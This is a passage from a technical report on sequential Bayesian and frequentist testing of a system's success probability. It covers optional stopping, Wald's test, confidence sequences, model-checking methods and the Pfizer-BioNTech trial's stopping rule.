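After 43 straight successes, the rule stops testing and gives the interval from 0.9 to 1. The posterior probability that $p$ lies below 0.9 is then $0.9^{44} = 0.0097$, more than eight times the supposed limit.

The $1/T$ bound compares two hypotheses fixed before the first run, but here the interval depends on the results. For one particular interval, such as 0.9 to 1, the formula does limit how often the rule reports it when $p$ lies outside it. But a tester wants to avoid every interval that misses $p$, and the rule can report many different ones, each with its own small chance of error.

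The calibration argument applies unchanged, so over systems drawn from the prior, at most a fraction $1-c$ (1% in this example) of the reported intervals miss $p$. The fraction can't be much lower, because the rule stops as soon as the posterior probability passes $c$.

### Computing the error at a fixed p

For any rule with a maximum number of trials, a tester can calculate the exact error at any $p$ without simulation. Let $R(s,f)$ be the probability that the test reaches $s$ successes and $f$ failures without having stopped earlier. Start from $R(0,0) = 1$ and work forwards:

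$$R(s,f) = p\,R(s-1,f) + (1-p)\,R(s,f-1),$$

leaving out a term if the counts are impossible or if the rule stops at that earlier point. Whenever the rule stops at $(s,f)$, add $R(s,f)$ to the total for acceptance or rejection. Whatever remains at the last trial is the probability of "undecided".

Here are the first four trials of the posterior-threshold rule for a controller with $p = 0.95$:

| Trial | Still undecided | Rejected at this trial | Rejected so far |
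|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $R(1,0) = 0.9500$ | $R(0,1) = 0.0500$ | 0.0500 |
| 2 | $R(2,0) = 0.9025$ | $R(1,1) = 0.0475$ | 0.0975 |
| 3 | $R(3,0) = 0.8574$, $R(2,1) = 0.0451$ | none | 0.0975 |
| 4 | $R(4,0) = 0.8145$, $R(3,1) = 0.0857$ | $R(2,2) = 0.0023$ | 0.0998 |

At trial 3, $R(2,1)$ has only one term, $0.05 \times 0.9025$, because the test stops at $(1,1)$. At trial 4, $R(3,1)$ has two terms, $0.95 \times 0.0451$ and $0.05 \times 0.8574$.

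Continuing to trial 26 brings the chance of rejection to 13.0%, and three-quarters of that comes from the first two runs. A tester who wants to lower this chance should therefore change the early boundary, for example by requiring a minimum number of runs. With a maximum of 100 trials, there are at most 5,151 pairs of counts, so a computer can finish the calculation in a fraction of a second.

It is even quicker to count paths. Every path to $(s,f)$ has the same probability, $p^s(1-p)^f$, so the tester can run the recursion once with both multipliers set to 1, which gives the number of surviving paths to each stopping point. The acceptance points of the Bayes-factor rule with $T = 19$ run from 10 trials with no failures to 67 with five. Writing $q = 1-p$, its chance of accepting within 67 trials is

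$$p^{10} + 10p^{21}q + 162p^{32}q^2 + 3184p^{42}q^3 + 66404p^{52}q^4 + 1454540p^{62}q^5.$$

The 10 appears because the one failure must come in the first ten runs, or the test would already have ended in acceptance. This formula gives the error at every $p$ below 0.9, and integrating it over the prior gives the average error.

### Why a 5% bound and a 53% error are both true

| Success probability $p$ | Chance that the rule falsely accepts within 67 trials |
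|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 13.5% |
| 0.85 | 29.0% |
| 0.89 | 52.6% |
| Average over the uniform prior below 0.9 | 4.5% |

The average of 4.5% is below the $1/T$ bound, which is 5.3% for $T = 19$. But a controller with $p = 0.89$ passes the rule more than half the time. It passes 31% of the time just by succeeding in all of its first ten trials.

Both are true because the average includes many very bad systems. Under a uniform prior, more than half of the bad systems have $p$ below 0.5, and the rule almost never accepts those. Only one bad system in nine has $p$ between 0.8 and 0.9, but these account for more than three-quarters of the average error.

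Real workshops rarely look like this, because engineers fix the obvious faults before formal testing. The bad systems that reach the tester therefore tend to fall just short of the requirement. If the bad controllers' values of $p$ were spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, the average false acceptance rate would be 32%. The theorem would still be correct, but its prior would no longer describe the workshop.

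A tester who doesn't mind accepting a system with $p = 0.89$ can look at the error rate for $p = 0.8$ instead, which is still 13.5%.

Checking after every run increases the error rate. Suppose the tester instead ran 67 trials, checked once at the end, and accepted if the Bayes factor was above 19, which means at most five failures. A controller with $p = 0.89$ would then pass 24% of the time, compared with 53% when the tester checks after every run. The average error would be 1.0% instead of 4.5%. However, a tester who checks after every run can finish testing an excellent controller in ten runs.

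### What happens if the tester never gives up

Setting a maximum number of trials keeps these errors from becoming certain. Suppose there is no maximum and $p$ equals $\theta$ exactly. The number of successes after $n$ trials then has mean $n\theta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n\theta(1-\theta)}$. Let $z_n$ be the number of standard deviations by which the observed successes exceed $n\theta$. For large $n$ and any smooth prior that is positive around $\theta$, the posterior probability that $p \geq \theta$ is close to the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $z_n$, so it passes 0.95 when $z_n$ passes about 1.645.

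At any single large $n$ that happens only 5% of the time. But the tester looks at every $n$, and each new run gives $z_n$ another chance to wander. The **law of the iterated logarithm**, which Aleksandr Khinchin proved for coin tosses in 1924, describes how far it wanders. With probability one,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{z_n}{\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}} = 1.$$

However long the test runs, $z_n$ keeps coming close to $\sqrt{2 \ln\ln n}$. Since that quantity grows without limit, $z_n$ eventually exceeds any fixed number, including 1.645. By symmetry, it also eventually falls below any negative number. A test with two thresholds is therefore certain to end, and the verdict depends on which threshold $z_n$ happens to reach first. If the tester stops only when the system passes, the system is certain to pass eventually.

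The same problem affects ordinary significance tests. Sanborn and Hills, in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, tabulate the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at the 5% level when the researcher tests repeatedly as data come in. The chance is 5% with one test, 14% with five, 25% with 20 and 32% with 50, and approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without bound.

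If $p$ is slightly below $\theta$, the shortfall eventually pulls $z_n$ down permanently, so a false acceptance is no longer certain. But this takes longer the closer $p$ is to $\theta$, so for a tester who stops only to accept, the chance of a false acceptance approaches 100% as $p$ approaches $\theta$ from below. Calibration still holds because the prior gives very little probability to values that close to $\theta$.

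The quantity $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ grows very slowly, from about 2.3 after a million trials to 2.5 after a billion. With a uniform prior and $\theta = 0.9$, the Bayes-factor rule with $T = 1000$ accepts when $z_n$ reaches about 2.4 and rejects when it falls to about −3.7, so a system whose success probability is exactly $\theta$ would usually run for thousands of trials without a verdict. Lower thresholds can produce wrong verdicts within ordinary testing budgets. By trial 26, the posterior-threshold rule with $c = 0.95$ has rejected a controller that just meets the requirement ($p = 0.9$) 33% of the time.

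### The dispute over optional stopping

In statistics, **optional stopping** means looking at the results to decide whether to continue testing. Bayesians have long argued about whether it does any harm, and psychologists took up the argument in the 2010s after many published findings failed to replicate.

The stopping rule doesn't change the posterior. In *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) explain that a stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same constant under both hypotheses, so the constant cancels in the Bayes factor. But the stopping rule does affect error rates. In the published version of the paper, they write that anyone calculating error rates over repeated tests has to include the stopping rule, and that leaving it out is "really no better than making up data".

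#### Rouder's simulations

In *Optional stopping*, Rouder (2014) set out to show that posterior odds keep their meaning when an experimenter uses the data to decide when to stop. He simulated 20,000 experiments in which a treatment had no effect and 20,000 in which it had an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, with ten observations in each experiment. He then selected the experiments with posterior odds near 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect. If those odds were accurate, about 3.5 times as many of the selected experiments should have come from the no-effect group as from the other group. The no-effect group supplied 3,072 and the other group 858, a ratio of 3.6.

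Rouder then let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations. The distribution of the odds changed completely, with clumps at the stopping thresholds, but the odds still matched the observed ratios. They also matched when the simulation drew a new effect size from the prior for each experiment, and when a significance test determined when each experiment stopped. In that last case, the significance test was wrong 11.5% of the time instead of 5%.

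These simulations illustrate the calibration theorem, which already implied their result. Rouder concluded that researchers should consider optional stopping in practice, and that critics such as Sanborn and Hills were wrong to judge Bayesian results under some hypothetical truth. On this view, a Bayesian decides what to believe from the data in hand.

#### De Heide and Grünwald's reply

De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept Rouder's simulations but dispute what they imply for practice. Rouder generated the data from the same prior that the analysis used, whereas most researchers choose a prior for convenience and don't believe that real parameters are drawn from it.

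They therefore kept the standard prior in the analysis but fixed the true values. In one simulation, wheat grew to an average of 1 metre with an old fertilizer and 1.3 metres with a new one. With ten observations per experiment, the stated odds were slightly off. When experiments could stop at odds of 10 to 1, the odds in those that stopped early were, on average, considerably higher than the evidence justified. Another simulation used yes-or-no data, which is closer to the trials in this report. Either 50% of both men and women favoured the Democrats, or 45% of men and 55% of women did. With 100 people of each sex, the stated and observed odds roughly agreed, but under optional stopping they no longer did.

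**Strong calibration**, the property that failed, means that the stated odds are right for each fixed value of the parameter, not only on average over the prior. It holds for a few special parameters, such as the unknown spread of bell-shaped data, but success probabilities lack the symmetry it requires.

The Bayes-factor rule for the fuel controller fails in the same way. After ten straight successes, the Bayes factor is 19.7. Suppose the good controllers in one workshop all have $p = 0.95$ and the bad ones all have $p = 0.89$. Ten successes are then only $0.95^{10}/0.89^{10} \approx 1.9$ times as probable from a good controller as from a bad one.

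The prior causes this gap, not the stopping rule, as a defender of Rouder could fairly point out. The ratio would be 1.9 for any tester who saw ten successes in ten runs, including one who had planned exactly ten. But the stopping rule affects how often a tester acts on a misleading record like this one. A tester using the sequential rule decides when the record looks best, which is why looking after every run raised the false acceptance rate at $p = 0.89$ from 24% to 53%.

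#### Does anyone believe the prior?

De Heide and Grünwald suggest checking whether a tester really holds a prior by offering a bet on it. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts about ten times as much probability on $p$ being within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as on $p$ being between 0.49 and 0.51. Anyone who believes it should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if $p$ is in the first range and costs 100 cents if it is in the second. De Heide and Grünwald proposed this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the Jeffreys prior for testing, and most refused.

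The Jeffreys prior also has the problem that the recipe for it depends on the stopping rule. With a fixed number of trials, the recipe gives Beta(½, ½). If the tester plans to stop after a fixed number of successes, the expected number of trials is proportional to $1/p$, and the recipe gives a density proportional to $p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1/2}$, whose integral is infinite. A tester can still use Beta(½, ½) whatever the stopping rule, and the calibration theorem will apply, but the recipe no longer justifies choosing that prior when the number of trials isn't fixed.

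Rouder had already considered the case in which both hypotheses are wrong. In one simulation, the true effect was zero, the hypotheses were a small positive effect and a small negative one, and sampling stopped early only when the odds reached 10 to 1 in favour of the positive effect. Those odds came up twice as often as odds of 10 to 1 for the negative effect. Rouder notes in a footnote that a researcher who keeps sampling can always reach 10 to 1 in this situation. Rouder argued that posterior odds between two badly wrong models contain no useful information under any stopping rule, so the analyst should choose better models. That is sound advice, but it means that a tester whose models are only roughly right can no longer be assured that the stopping rule doesn't matter.

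The two sides ended up closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The 2018 paper thanks Rouder for pointing out errors in an earlier draft. The published version, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2020), changed the "is" in the preprint's title to "can be". It also agrees that optional stopping is harmless for someone whose prior expresses real beliefs.

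#### Testing with a convenience prior

Most testers of the kind described here choose a uniform prior because it is simple. Their posterior still correctly combines that prior with the data, whatever their reason for stopping. The calibration theorem and the $1/T$ bound also still hold, but they apply to a workshop whose systems have uniformly distributed success probabilities, which isn't the tester's workshop. The theorem therefore doesn't support a tester's claim that "at most 5% of accepted systems are bad" in the real world.

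The claim would be justified for a manufacturer that has records of hundreds of earlier controllers, fits the prior to those records, and keeps building controllers in the same way.

Bayarri and colleagues show that the Bayes factor also controls errors over repeated tests, which gives a defence of it that doesn't rely on believing the prior. However, their result concerns a hypothesis that fixes a single value, such as "the effect is exactly zero". Hendriksen and colleagues explain that the $1/T$ bound applies to the average error across the values in the hypothesis that the tester might wrongly reject. With a single value, that average is just the error at that value. "The system falls short of 90%" covers every $p$ from 0 to 0.9, so the average can be small even when the error at 0.89 is large.

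Hendriksen and colleagues suggest that in exploratory work, it may be enough that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule. When health or money depends on the result, they expect most researchers to want an error guarantee that holds for every value of the parameter, and they advise caution with Bayes factors. In that case, a tester can use the forward recursion to calculate the error rates at several values of $p$ just below and just above $\theta$, and publish them with the rule. If they are too high, the tester needs higher thresholds, a minimum number of runs, or a rule designed to limit the error rate at every $p$.

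## Choosing a rule that holds whatever the true success probability

A tester who can't defend a prior may want error limits that hold for each value of $p$ separately. For the fuel controller, that could mean at most a 5% chance of accepting it if $p$ is below 0.9, and at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if $p$ is 0.9 or more.

No test that always reaches a verdict within a fixed number of runs can meet both limits. Its chance of accepting the controller is a polynomial in $p$, so it changes smoothly. If that chance is at least 95% at $p = 0.9$, it is still close to 95% at $p = 0.8999$, where the limit is 5%. The tester therefore has to give something up. Wald's test does not guarantee the limits for systems whose success probability is close to $\theta$. A confidence sequence keeps both limits, but the test may never end. The tester can also tune the posterior threshold for a fixed budget,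 but some tests will then end undecided.

### Wald's test and the indifference region

Wald's **sequential probability ratio test** compares two single values of $p$, one on each side of $\theta$. Suppose the tester picks 0.85 and 0.95. The band between them is the **indifference region**, and by choosing it the tester declares that either verdict is tolerable for a controller whose $p$ lies inside. The test tracks how much more probable the results are at the upper value than at the lower one:

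$$L = \frac{0.95^{s}\,0.05^{f}}{0.85^{s}\,0.15^{f}}.$$

With a 5% limit on each error, the tester:

1. starts with $L = 1$;
2. multiplies $L$ by $0.95/0.85 \approx 1.118$ after a success, or by $0.05/0.15 = 1/3$ after a failure;
3. accepts if $L \geq 19$, rejects if $L \leq 1/19$, and otherwise runs another trial.

Adding logarithms is easier. A success adds 0.111 and a failure subtracts 1.099, so one failure cancels almost ten successes. The tester accepts when the total reaches 2.944 and rejects when it reaches −2.944. Acceptance takes 27 straight successes, which bring the total to 3.003. With one failure, the earliest possible acceptance is at run 38, and with two it is at run 49. Rejection takes at least three failures, and three are enough only if they all come in the first six runs.

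If the tester allows a false acceptance rate of $a$ and a false rejection rate of $r$, Wald's thresholds are $(1-r)/a$ for acceptance and $r/(1-a)$ for rejection. The acceptance threshold here is 19, so every record that leads to acceptance is at least 19 times as probable at $p = 0.95$ as at $p = 0.85$. Summed over these records, the chance of acceptance at 0.85 is at most 1/19 of the chance at 0.95, so it can't exceed 5.3%. A tester who wants a strict 5% limit can raise the threshold to 20, and the earliest acceptance still takes 27 straight successes. The chance of acceptance is even smaller below 0.85, because a less reliable controller is always less likely to pass.

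In practice the errors are usually lower than these bounds, because $L$ tends to overshoot its boundary. Legay and Delahaye give an example with values of 0.3 and 0.5, a 20% limit on false rejection and a 10% limit on false acceptance. The theory guarantees only 22.2% and 12.5%, but 10,000 simulated tests gave 17.5% and 8.2%. (Their description of the test swaps the two verdicts, so that strong evidence for the lower value leads to acceptance.)

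The argument uses only the probabilities at 0.85 and 0.95, so it doesn't cover the values between them. At $p \approx 0.908$ the gains from successes and the losses from failures balance on average, and a controller is about equally likely to pass or fail. A controller with $p = 0.9$, which just meets the requirement, fails the test about 60% of the time, and one with $p = 0.89$ passes more than a quarter of the time. These error rates are acceptable if mistakes start to matter only at 0.85 and 0.95, but not if a contract requires 90%.

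In return, the test is short, averaging about 43 runs at $p = 0.85$, 55 at $p = 0.95$ and 80 near the balance point. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates at the two chosen values needs fewer runs on average at either of them. Narrowing the region takes many more runs. With values of 0.89 and 0.91, the tester needs 133 straight successes to accept, and testing a controller with $p$ near the middle takes about 2,000 runs.

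### Confidence sequences and the prior-posterior ratio

A **confidence sequence** is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that all of them contain the true $p$. Because this guarantee covers all the intervals at once, the tester can look at the results after every run and stop for any reason.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, showed how to build one from a Bayesian posterior. For each candidate value of $p$, the tester calculates the **prior-posterior ratio**:

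$$R_n(p) = \frac{\text{prior density at } p}{\text{posterior density at } p \text{ after } n \text{ trials}}.$$

The ratio starts at 1 and grows as the data make that value less plausible. For a 95% confidence sequence, the tester keeps every value whose ratio is below 20 (1/0.05).

This works because the ratio for the *true* $p$ rarely gets that high. Let $m$ be the posterior mean, which is also the forecast probability that the next run succeeds. By Bayes' theorem, a success multiplies the posterior density at $p$ by $p/m$, and a failure multiplies it by $(1-p)/(1-m)$. The ratio changes by the inverse of these factors. If $p$ is the true value, a success comes with probability $p$, so the average factor is

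$$p\cdot\frac{m}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-m}{1-p} = m + (1-m) = 1.$$

This holds however good or bad the forecast $m$ is. For example, with a uniform prior and a true $p$ of 0.9, the first run moves the ratio from 1 down to 0.56 with probability 0.9, or up to 5 with probability 0.1, so the average is 1. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, is a **martingale**.

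**Ville's inequality**, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a fortune gets large. If a martingale starts at 1 and can't go negative, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. To see why, suppose the tester freezes the ratio the first time it reaches 20. The frozen ratio still averages 1 after any number of runs. If more than 5% of tests had reached 20, those tests alone would bring the average above 1.

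So the true $p$ stays in the kept set throughout the test with a probability of at least 95%. The test eventually drops any wrong value, because the ratio for that value grows without limit. Lindon and Malek (2020) proved this growth in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, which studied the same ratio as a way to detect faults in online experiments while the data are still arriving.

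### Applying the sequence to the fuel controller

With a uniform prior, the prior density is 1 everywhere, so the tester keeps every $p$ whose posterior density exceeds 0.05. After 18 successes in 20 runs, these values run from 0.59 to 0.996, compared with 0.696 to 0.970 for the equal-tailed credible interval.

The tester accepts once every value below 0.9 has been excluded. After $n$ straight successes the density at 0.9 is $(n+1)\,0.9^n$, which first falls below 0.05 at $n = 69$ (0.049, against 0.053 at $n = 68$). Acceptance therefore takes 69 straight successes, while the posterior-threshold rule with $c = 0.95$ needs only 28. By run 69 the posterior probability that the controller meets the requirement is 99.94%, so the 95% attached to the sequence is not a posterior probability. For this reason, Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood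 Mixing*, warn against treating the set of remaining values as a credible region. The tester rejects once every value from 0.9 up has been excluded, which happens if the first two runs both fail.

Either kind of wrong verdict can occur only if the kept set has excluded the true $p$. The chance of a wrong verdict is therefore at most 5% at every $p$, with no indifference region.

The drawback is a longer test. For a controller with $p = 0.95$, the logarithm of the ratio at 0.9 grows by about 0.017 per run. At $p = 0.91$, it grows about 30 times more slowly. If $p$ is exactly 0.9, there is at least a 95% chance that the test never reaches a verdict.

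The prior matters much less here than in the earlier rules. Any prior that gives some weight to every value, and that the tester fixes before seeing data, produces a valid sequence. A badly wrong prior gives wider intervals than one centred on the truth, but the error limit still holds. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a uniform prior for testers who have no idea what the true value is.

Their application was sampling from a finite list without repeats, which also suits a tester with a fixed set of test cases. In one simulated poll of 1,000 people, 650 of whom preferred one candidate, the sequence was enough to identify the majority after 123 calls. If the pollster keeps calling until everyone has answered, the interval shrinks to a single number.

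### A one-sided version

A tester who mainly wants to show that $p \geq 0.9$ can do better than 69 by spreading the prior only over the values that meet the requirement. A uniform prior on 0.9 to 1 has a density of 10. The prior-posterior ratio is then undefined below 0.9, where both densities are zero, but the tester can compare likelihoods directly:

$$M_n(q) = \frac{\int_{0.9}^{1} 10\,u^{s}(1-u)^{f}\,du}{q^{s}(1-q)^{f}}.$$

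The numerator is the average probability of the record over the good values, and the denominator is its probability at one candidate value $q$. For any fixed $u$, the ratio $u^s(1-u)^f/\big(q^s(1-q)^f\big)$ is a martingale when $q$ is the true value, because each new trial multiplies it by a factor whose average is $q\cdot\frac{u}{q} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{1-u}{1-q} = 1$. An average of such ratios is also a martingale. Kirschner and colleagues prove this for any prior that the tester fixes before seeing data.

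The tester accepts as soon as $M_n(0.9) \geq 20$. After $n$ straight successes,

$$M_n(0.9) = \frac{10\,(1-0.9^{\,n+1})}{(n+1)\,0.9^{\,n}},$$

which is 19.2 at $n = 42$ and 20.9 at $n = 43$. Acceptance therefore takes 43 straight successes.

The calculation uses only the value 0.9, yet it limits false acceptance for every $p$ below 0.9:

1. If the observed success rate $s/n$ is 0.9 or less, the record is at least as probable at 0.9 as at any higher value, so $M_n(0.9)$ is at most 1. Acceptance can therefore happen only when $s/n$ is above 0.9.
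2. When $s/n$ is above 0.9, the record is less probable at any $p$ below 0.9 than at 0.9 itself. The denominator is smaller, so $M_n(p)$ is larger than $M_n(0.9)$ and has also reached 20.
3. If that $p$ is the true value, Ville's inequality says that $M_n(p)$ ever reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%. So the chance of false acceptance is at most 5%.

$M_n(0.9) = 10\,Q/d$, where $Q$ is the posterior probability that $p \geq 0.9$ under a uniform prior on $[0, 1]$, and $d$ is the posterior density at 0.9. Computing it requires no new software.

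The Bayes factor with a uniform prior has the same numerator as $M_n(0.9)$, but it divides by the average probability of the data over all the bad values. $M_n(0.9)$ divides by the probability of the data at 0.9, which is at the edge of the bad range and is the hardest bad value to rule out. After ten straight successes, the Bayes factor is 19.7 and $M_n(0.9)$ is 1.8.

To control false rejection, the tester can also run a mirror-image calculation, with the prior spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. This puts a separate 5% limit on the chance of false rejection for every $p$ at or above 0.9.

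### Reused intervals in model checking

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that many verification methods break their guarantees by repeatedly checking confidence intervals designed to be checked once. A Markov decision process is a model in which someone chooses an action in each state and the next state is then random. Such a system has no single success probability, but each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to the next states, which a tester can estimate by repeated sampling.

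The usual procedure samples the system, calculates a confidence interval for every transition probability, and works out bounds on the best achievable chance of reaching a goal. If the bounds are too wide, it collects more samples and starts again. Six of the seven earlier works that Kueffner and colleagues list give each round the full error allowance, as if it were the only one. By the law of the iterated logarithm, there are transition probabilities for which the standard intervals, including Clopper-Pearson, are certain to miss the true value at some point if the rounds go on forever. The proofs in those six works are therefore wrong, but this doesn't show how often their published results were wrong.

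The seventh work, from 2019, keeps its rule valid by dividing the error allowance among the rounds, giving each round half the share of the one before. This is safe but wasteful, because it treats each round as a new experiment even though most of the data carry over from earlier rounds.

Kueffner and colleagues replaced the intervals with confidence sequences. One of them, BetaTest, uses a Beta distribution to forecast each result and updates it after each sample. It then multiplies a running total by the forecast probability of the observed result, divided by that result's probability under the candidate value. This total is another form of the prior-posterior ratio. They used a uniform prior to avoid fitting the method to their benchmarks. Their best method, ValueTest, skips the individual probabilities and directly tests the quantity that the program needs.

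They ran 20 methods on 16 benchmark models, ten times each, and compared the number of samples each method needed with the number the best method needed on the same model. The scores below are geometric means over the models, so a score of 1 would mean a method was best on every model.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| BetaTest, uniform prior | 1.5 |
| Best conventional three-step method | 5.9 |
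| 2019 method, reimplemented | 50 |

The headline claim that the new tool needs 50 times fewer samples on average comes from the last row, which compares the 2019 method with whichever method was best on each model. The researchers rewrote the 2019 method because the original code had a bug, but they kept its first round of at least 100,000 sampled paths, which puts it at a disadvantage on small models. BetaTest needs about four times fewer samples than the best conventional method, which uses smaller rounds and Clopper-Pearson intervals. That is probably the fairer estimate of what the sequences contribute, though part of the saving comes from updating the bounds continuously and using them to decide where to sample next.

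### Tuning the posterior threshold

The tester can also keep the posterior-threshold rule and raise $c$ until the error rate is acceptable. This requires choosing a maximum number of trials, say 100, and listing the points at which the tester will check the posterior.

The tester only has to check the false acceptance rate at $p = 0.9$. Turning a failure into a success never makes acceptance less likely, so among bad controllers the chance of acceptance is highest just below 0.9, where it is practically the same as at 0.9. With a uniform prior, $c = 0.95$ and a look after every run, the path-counting method gives a false acceptance rate of 11.6% at $p = 0.9$, more than twice the limit.

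With $c = 0.98$, the tester accepts at run 37 with no failures, run 55 with one, run 72 with two and run 87 with three. A controller with four failures can't pass within 100 runs. Counting the paths that reach each point gives

$$0.9^{37} + 37(0.1)\,0.9^{54} + 1332(0.1)^2\,0.9^{70} + 48063(0.1)^3\,0.9^{84} \approx 0.048.$$

This is just inside the limit, and counting early rejections could only lower it. The rejection threshold needs its own adjustment, because a threshold of $Q \leq 0.02$ would still reject any controller that fails its first run, as 10% of controllers with $p = 0.9$ do. If a rule is too complicated for exact calculation, the tester can simulate it. With 10,000 simulated tests, an estimated error rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

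The table compares the rules for $\theta = 0.9$. The third column assumes that the controller fails on runs 20, 40, 60 and so on, a 95% success rate.

| Rule | Accepts after this many straight successes | Accepts at this run if every 20th fails | False acceptance at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior threshold, $c = 0.95$ | 28 | 75 | not near 0.9 |
| Wald's test, 0.85 against 0.95 | 27 | 38 | for $p$ up to 0.85 |
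| Posterior threshold, $c = 0.98$ | 37 | undecided at 100 | for every $p$ below 0.9, within 100 runs |
| One-sided sequence | 43 | 198 | for every $p$ below 0.9, with no limit on runs |
| Two-sided sequence | 69 | 356 | for every $p$ below 0.9, with no limit on runs |

The rules differ more than a comparison on straight successes suggests. For a controller that is good but not perfect, the two-sided sequence needs more than nine times as many runs as Wald's test. The tuned threshold is a reasonable choice when the budget is truly fixed. If the tester is still undecided after 100 runs and adds 100 more, the 4.8% no longer applies, whereas the sequences allow an extension at any time.

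### The 2020 vaccine trial

The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial used a tuned Beta-binomial rule, described in *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020). Half the participants received the vaccine and half a placebo. Each confirmed case of COVID-19 counted as one binomial trial, and the outcome was the patient's group.

A vaccine with no effect would leave the cases evenly split between the vaccinated and placebo groups. A vaccine with 30% efficacy cuts the infection rate to 70% of the placebo group's, so the vaccinated group would have $0.7/1.7 = 0.412$ of the cases. The requirement was an efficacy above 30%, which means a share below 0.412. The prior for this share was Beta(0.700102, 1), whose mean of 0.412 corresponds to a vaccine that just misses the requirement. After $x$ vaccinated cases out of $n$, the posterior was Beta($0.700102 + x$, $1 + n - x$).

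The plan had four interim looks and a final analysis, and it limited the chance of declaring success to 2.5% if the true efficacy was 30%. Requiring a posterior probability above 0.975 at all five looks would have raised that chance to roughly 7%. The statisticians instead required a probability above 0.995 at the interim looks and above 0.986 at the end.

| Total cases | Most vaccinated cases allowed for success | Chance of success at this look if efficacy is 30% |
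|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 62 | 15 | 0.3% |
| 92 | 25 | 0.2% |
| 120 | 35 | 0.2% |
| 164 | 53 | 0.7% |

The overall chance of a false success was 2.1%. The same calculation gave a 44% chance of success for a vaccine with 50% efficacy, 87% at 60% efficacy, and more than 99.9% at 70%. The plan also allowed the trial to stop for lack of benefit if the beta-binomial forecast gave less than a 5% chance of success at the final analysis.

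The trial team skipped the planned look at 32 cases for operational reasons and kept the thresholds as they were. This couldn't make a false success more likely, because it only removed an opportunity to declare success. Castaneda reported that the first interim analysis came at 94 cases and showed an efficacy of more than 90%. The nearest planned look, at 92 cases, required 62.7%.

At the final analysis, 8 of the 170 cases were in the vaccinated group. Ji and Yuan (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis for the BNT162b2 COVID-19 ...*, reproduced the published 95% credible interval for efficacy, 90.3% to 97.6%. They put the posterior probability that efficacy exceeds 30% at more than 0.9999, and the probability that it exceeds 90% at 0.98. They criticise the trial's main publication for calling the interval a confidence interval in one place and for leaving the posterior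 probabilities to the discussion section. They would also have modelled the infection rate in each group separately, because the trial followed two groups of people rather than sampling from a pool of cases. That model gives almost the same interval, 90.9% to 97.9%. With so few vaccinated cases, any of the thresholds discussed here would have given the same verdict.

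## Planning the number of trials

In the vaccine trial, 170 cases were enough because the vaccine's efficacy was far above the required 30%. A vaccine with 35% efficacy would have needed about 3,000 cases for an even chance of passing. A tester can calculate the number of trials needed before the first run. It depends mostly on how strict the requirement is and how far the system's true success probability is from it. A good stopping rule reduces this number, but only to a minimum that the tester can also calculate.

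### Runs without a failure

Acceptance takes the fewest trials when every trial succeeds. With a uniform prior, the probability that the system meets the requirement after $n$ straight successes is $1 - \theta^{n+1}$, so a credible level of 0.95 requires $\theta^{n+1} \leq 0.05$. The table gives the smallest such $n$, along with the counts for two of the other priors discussed earlier.

| Required level $\theta$ | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Equal weights on meeting and missing $\theta$ |
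|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 58 | 38 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 298 | 191 | 17 |
| 0.999 | 2,994 | 1,920 | 18 |
| 0.9999 | 29,955 | 19,207 | 18 |

The uniform column is close to $3/(1-\theta)$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln\theta \approx -(1-\theta)$ when $\theta$ is near 1. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. Conversely, after 300 successes and no failures, the tester can be about 95% sure that the system fails less than 3/300, or 1%, of the time.

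Each extra nine in $\theta$ multiplies the required number of trials by about ten. Raising the credible level has a much smaller effect. For $\theta = 0.99$, raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 increases the number of trials only from 298 to 687.

The Jeffreys prior needs about a third fewer successes than the uniform prior at every level. With equal weights, the count never rises above 18, however strict the requirement, so acceptance then depends almost entirely on the prior. (An assessor who can defend only a partial belief can use conservative Bayesian inference, which has its own formula for the count.)

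Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, gives a version that needs no prior. A system with $p$ below $\theta$ has a probability of less than $\theta^n$ of succeeding $n$ times in a row. If the tester accepts only after $n$ straight successes, the chance of false acceptance is at most 5% when $\theta^n \leq 0.05$. For $\theta = 0.99$, this takes 299 successes, one more than with the uniform prior.

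The guarantee covers only one attempt. For $\theta = 0.9$ the tester needs 29 straight successes. If the tester restarts the count after each failure, a controller with $p = 0.89$ is certain to pass eventually, after about 258 trials on average.

A plan that allows no failures will also often reject good systems. With $\theta = 0.99$, a system with $p = 0.995$ fails half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 298 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would have to fail about once in 2,800 runs, or 1/28 of the allowed rate. The tester should therefore plan for some failures. With a uniform prior, the required number of trials rises from 298 to 472 if one fails and to 627 if two do.

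### Systems close to the required level

Most systems fail sometimes, and what matters then is the margin $p - \theta$. The number of trials follows from four steps:

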